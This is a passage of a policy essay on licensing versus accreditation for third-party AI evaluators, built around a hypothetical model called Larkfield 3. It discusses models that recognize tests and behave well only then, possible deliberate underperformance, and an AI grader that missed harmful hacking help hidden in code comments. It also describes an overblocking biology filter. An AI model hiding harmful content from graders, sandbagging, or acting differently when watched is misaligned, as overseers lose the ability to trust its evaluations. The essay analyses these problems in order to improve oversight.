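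The lead can vouch that the tests suited the question, that people checked the AI's work by a stated method, and that the evidence supports the conclusion, but not that every grade is right. If a licensing board copied the engineers' rule on personal supervision, it would have to define what personal supervision means when AI agents do the work. It could require a minimum sample, complete logs and a grader that the developer did not make.

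Licensing makes one person responsible for those checks, while accreditation covers the grader itself, which belongs to the firm and may be used in many assessments. Inspectors could give the grader transcripts with known faults and count how many faults it missed.

### A model that may recognize the test

The alignment tests place Larkfield 3 in an imaginary office and give it chances to deceive its supervisor. It behaves well, but it may have recognized the test. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat and learn to tell when someone is evaluating them. METR staff report a related difficulty with tests of AI research skills in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

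Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognized the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this was no longer visible in newer models, and added, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

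Chiodo would sample a model's behavior when the model does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use do not help anticipate new problems. With grey-box access, which Larkfield has not granted, the team could also check Larkfield 3's internals for signs of deliberate underperformance.

Neither a licensing exam nor a firm's accreditation can certify a skill that the field has not yet developed. A code of conduct or an accreditation standard could require the team to write "the model did not deceive its supervisor in these tests" instead of "the model is honest". That would prevent an exaggerated claim, but readers would know no more about how the model behaves outside the tests.

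### A borderline result

Larkfield's safety plan requires stronger safeguards if a model answers at least 30 percent of a set of hard virology questions correctly. The model scored 27 percent on Larkfield's 200-question test and 34 percent on 200 similar questions written by the team. Each figure has a margin of error of more than six percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The Frontier Model Forum suggests repeating tests whose results fall near a threshold. But halving the margin would take about 800 questions, and Larkfield controls how long the team has.

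The lead decides that the model counts as over the threshold. Under licensing, the lead is personally responsible for that judgment. An accreditation standard would require a second expert at the firm to review it. The second expert is more likely to catch a mistake, and the license gives the lead a stronger reason to decide carefully, but neither makes the 200 questions more informative.

Larkfield replies that the team's grader was too generous and asks for softer wording. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors and respond to draft conclusions at set points. The auditors would record its objections, and an arbitrator could settle any remaining disputes. If the firm gives in to Larkfield, a licensed lead can refuse to sign. But the calculation of when honesty pays suggests that the firm could have a reason to give the report to someone more accommodating. If the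 law requires both individual licenses and firm accreditation, the replacement must also risk losing a license, and an inspector may later find the original draft.

The public will see only part of the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

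That is much better than silent deletion, but METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts cannot tell whether they would have interpreted it the same way. Larkfield's virology questions would also have to stay secret for safety reasons.

When the evidence is secret, readers have to rely more on the assessor's credentials, but it is also harder for them to know whether the assessor deserves those credentials. Few people know enough about the assessment to complain to a licensing board. But accreditation inspectors can routinely ask for complete reports, if the law lets them see a developer's secrets, and could check some of the work that other experts cannot.

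### Release, audit and a break-in

Larkfield adds a filter that blocks questions about viruses and releases the model on schedule. Neither the lead's license nor the firm's accreditation gives the team power to delay the release. Two weeks later, customers complain that the filter blocks ordinary biology questions, so Larkfield loosens it, and the report no longer describes the current product. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse after a material change. An accreditation body could adopt that rule, but someone would still have to notice the change.

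The yearly audit begins in the spring. The auditors ask for records of the cyber tests that Larkfield promised in its safety plan, and discover that staff ran them on an earlier version of the model. They also learn that employees use a more capable model internally, with fewer restrictions. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", or judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system. Whether the Illinois auditors must examine the internal model depends on the law and Larkfield's plan, not on their credentials.

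Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. This favors a firm, or several firms working together. If a group like SecureBio did the biology work as a subcontractor, accrediting only the lead firm would not show that the subcontractor's servers were safe. The rules would have to cover subcontractors or make the lead firm check them.

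In the summer, criminals use Larkfield 3 to break into a water company. Investigators discover that the model gave similar help in the pre-release tests. It put the instructions in the comments of a program, and the AI grader marked those transcripts as safe.

A licensing board could find out whether the lead checked the grader's work properly. If nobody had read the sample of transcripts, the board could suspend the lead. But a careful lead might have read 400 transcripts and been unlucky, in which case punishment would do little good. An accreditation body could look for every other assessment in which the firm used the same grader. That might matter more to the public, since other companies' models could have the same unnoticed weakness. Under either scheme, the water company would have to sue for its losses, and it would be more likely to find an insured defendant if the law required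 accreditation.

### How many people the work requires

Suppose six companies, the number that agreed in December to hire auditors, each release three major models a year. That makes 18 evaluations a year. AISI has worked at a slightly slower pace, studying more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Each evaluation takes ten specialists six weeks, and each company's yearly audit takes eight people 12 weeks. A specialist can spend 40 weeks a year on this work and needs the rest for holidays, training and writing new tests.

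The evaluations take 6 × 3 × 10 × 6 = 1,080 person-weeks, and the audits take 6 × 8 × 12 = 576. Dividing the total of 1,656 by 40 gives about 41 full-time specialists. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low | Starting figure | High | Specialists needed, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks per evaluation | 1 | 6 | 20 | 19 to 104 |
| Developers | 4 | 6 | 12 | 28 to 83 |
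| Specialists per evaluation | 6 | 10 | 20 | 31 to 68 |
| Major releases per developer each year | 2 | 3 | 5 | 32 to 59 |

The length of an evaluation matters most, because current practice and the proposals for improving it differ widely. Outsiders had about one week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while 20 weeks would be reasonable at level 2. If all four assumptions took their high values, the work would need about 630 specialists.

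Nobody seems to have published a good count of the people who could do this work. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) offers the closest figure, a rough one, suggesting that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If the plane holds 300, the starting estimate of 41 is about one in seven of them, and 104 is about a third. But these people work for developers, so most could not assess their own employer, and not all know how to test a model. Evaluation groups and governments employ other specialists. Finding 41 outside specialists therefore seems achievable, but finding 104 would be hard without recruiting heavily from developers.

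The yearly total also does not show temporary shortages. If four companies released models in the same six weeks, they would need 40 evaluators at once, compared with an average of 27 over the year. A shortage of biologists who can safely test for weapons risks could delay all four releases.

If only the lead needs a license, about five full-time leads could sign every evaluation and audit. Licensing everyone on the team would require 41 license holders and exclude anyone who had not yet qualified. Forty-one specialists would staff only about four ten-person firms, so suspending one firm's accreditation would remove roughly a quarter of the capacity.

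### The steps compared

The table shows what each requirement would change for Larkfield, compared with having neither.

| Step | Personal license | Firm accreditation | What requiring both adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the assessor and scope | Larkfield still decides | Larkfield still decides | Nothing |
| Access | Lead can refuse to sign | Firm can prove its security and refuse poor terms | Little without a legal right of access |
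| Biological and cyber tests | Lead has shown basic knowledge | Firm has specialists, equipment and a safe network | A qualified lead with adequate resources |
| AI agents as testers | Lead answers for the checks | Inspectors test the grader | Checks on both the tool and its use |
| Alignment tests that the model may recognize | More careful wording | More careful wording | Nothing |
| Judgment | Personal responsibility | Review by a second expert | Both safeguards |
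| Report with secret evidence | Board may see it after a complaint | Inspectors can read it routinely | Discipline for problems that inspectors find |
| Dispute | Lead has grounds to refuse | Firm must keep drafts and objections | Harder to replace the lead quietly |
| Release | No power to delay | No power to delay | Nothing |
| Yearly audit | A qualified person signs | Firm must supply the full range of skills | Both safeguards |
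| Later incident | Board can suspend a careless lead | Inspectors can trace a faulty tool; insurance is likelier | Action against both causes |

Accreditation changes more about how the team works than licensing does, largely because the firm owns the servers, the graders and the files. A license matters most when the lead has to make a close decision or withstand pressure to change it. Requiring both helps most after the team finds something that Larkfield or the firm would prefer to leave out.

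If the law made Larkfield wait for a signature, one lead's refusal to sign could matter more than every improvement in the firm's procedures. As the case stands, Larkfield can release the model without the signature.
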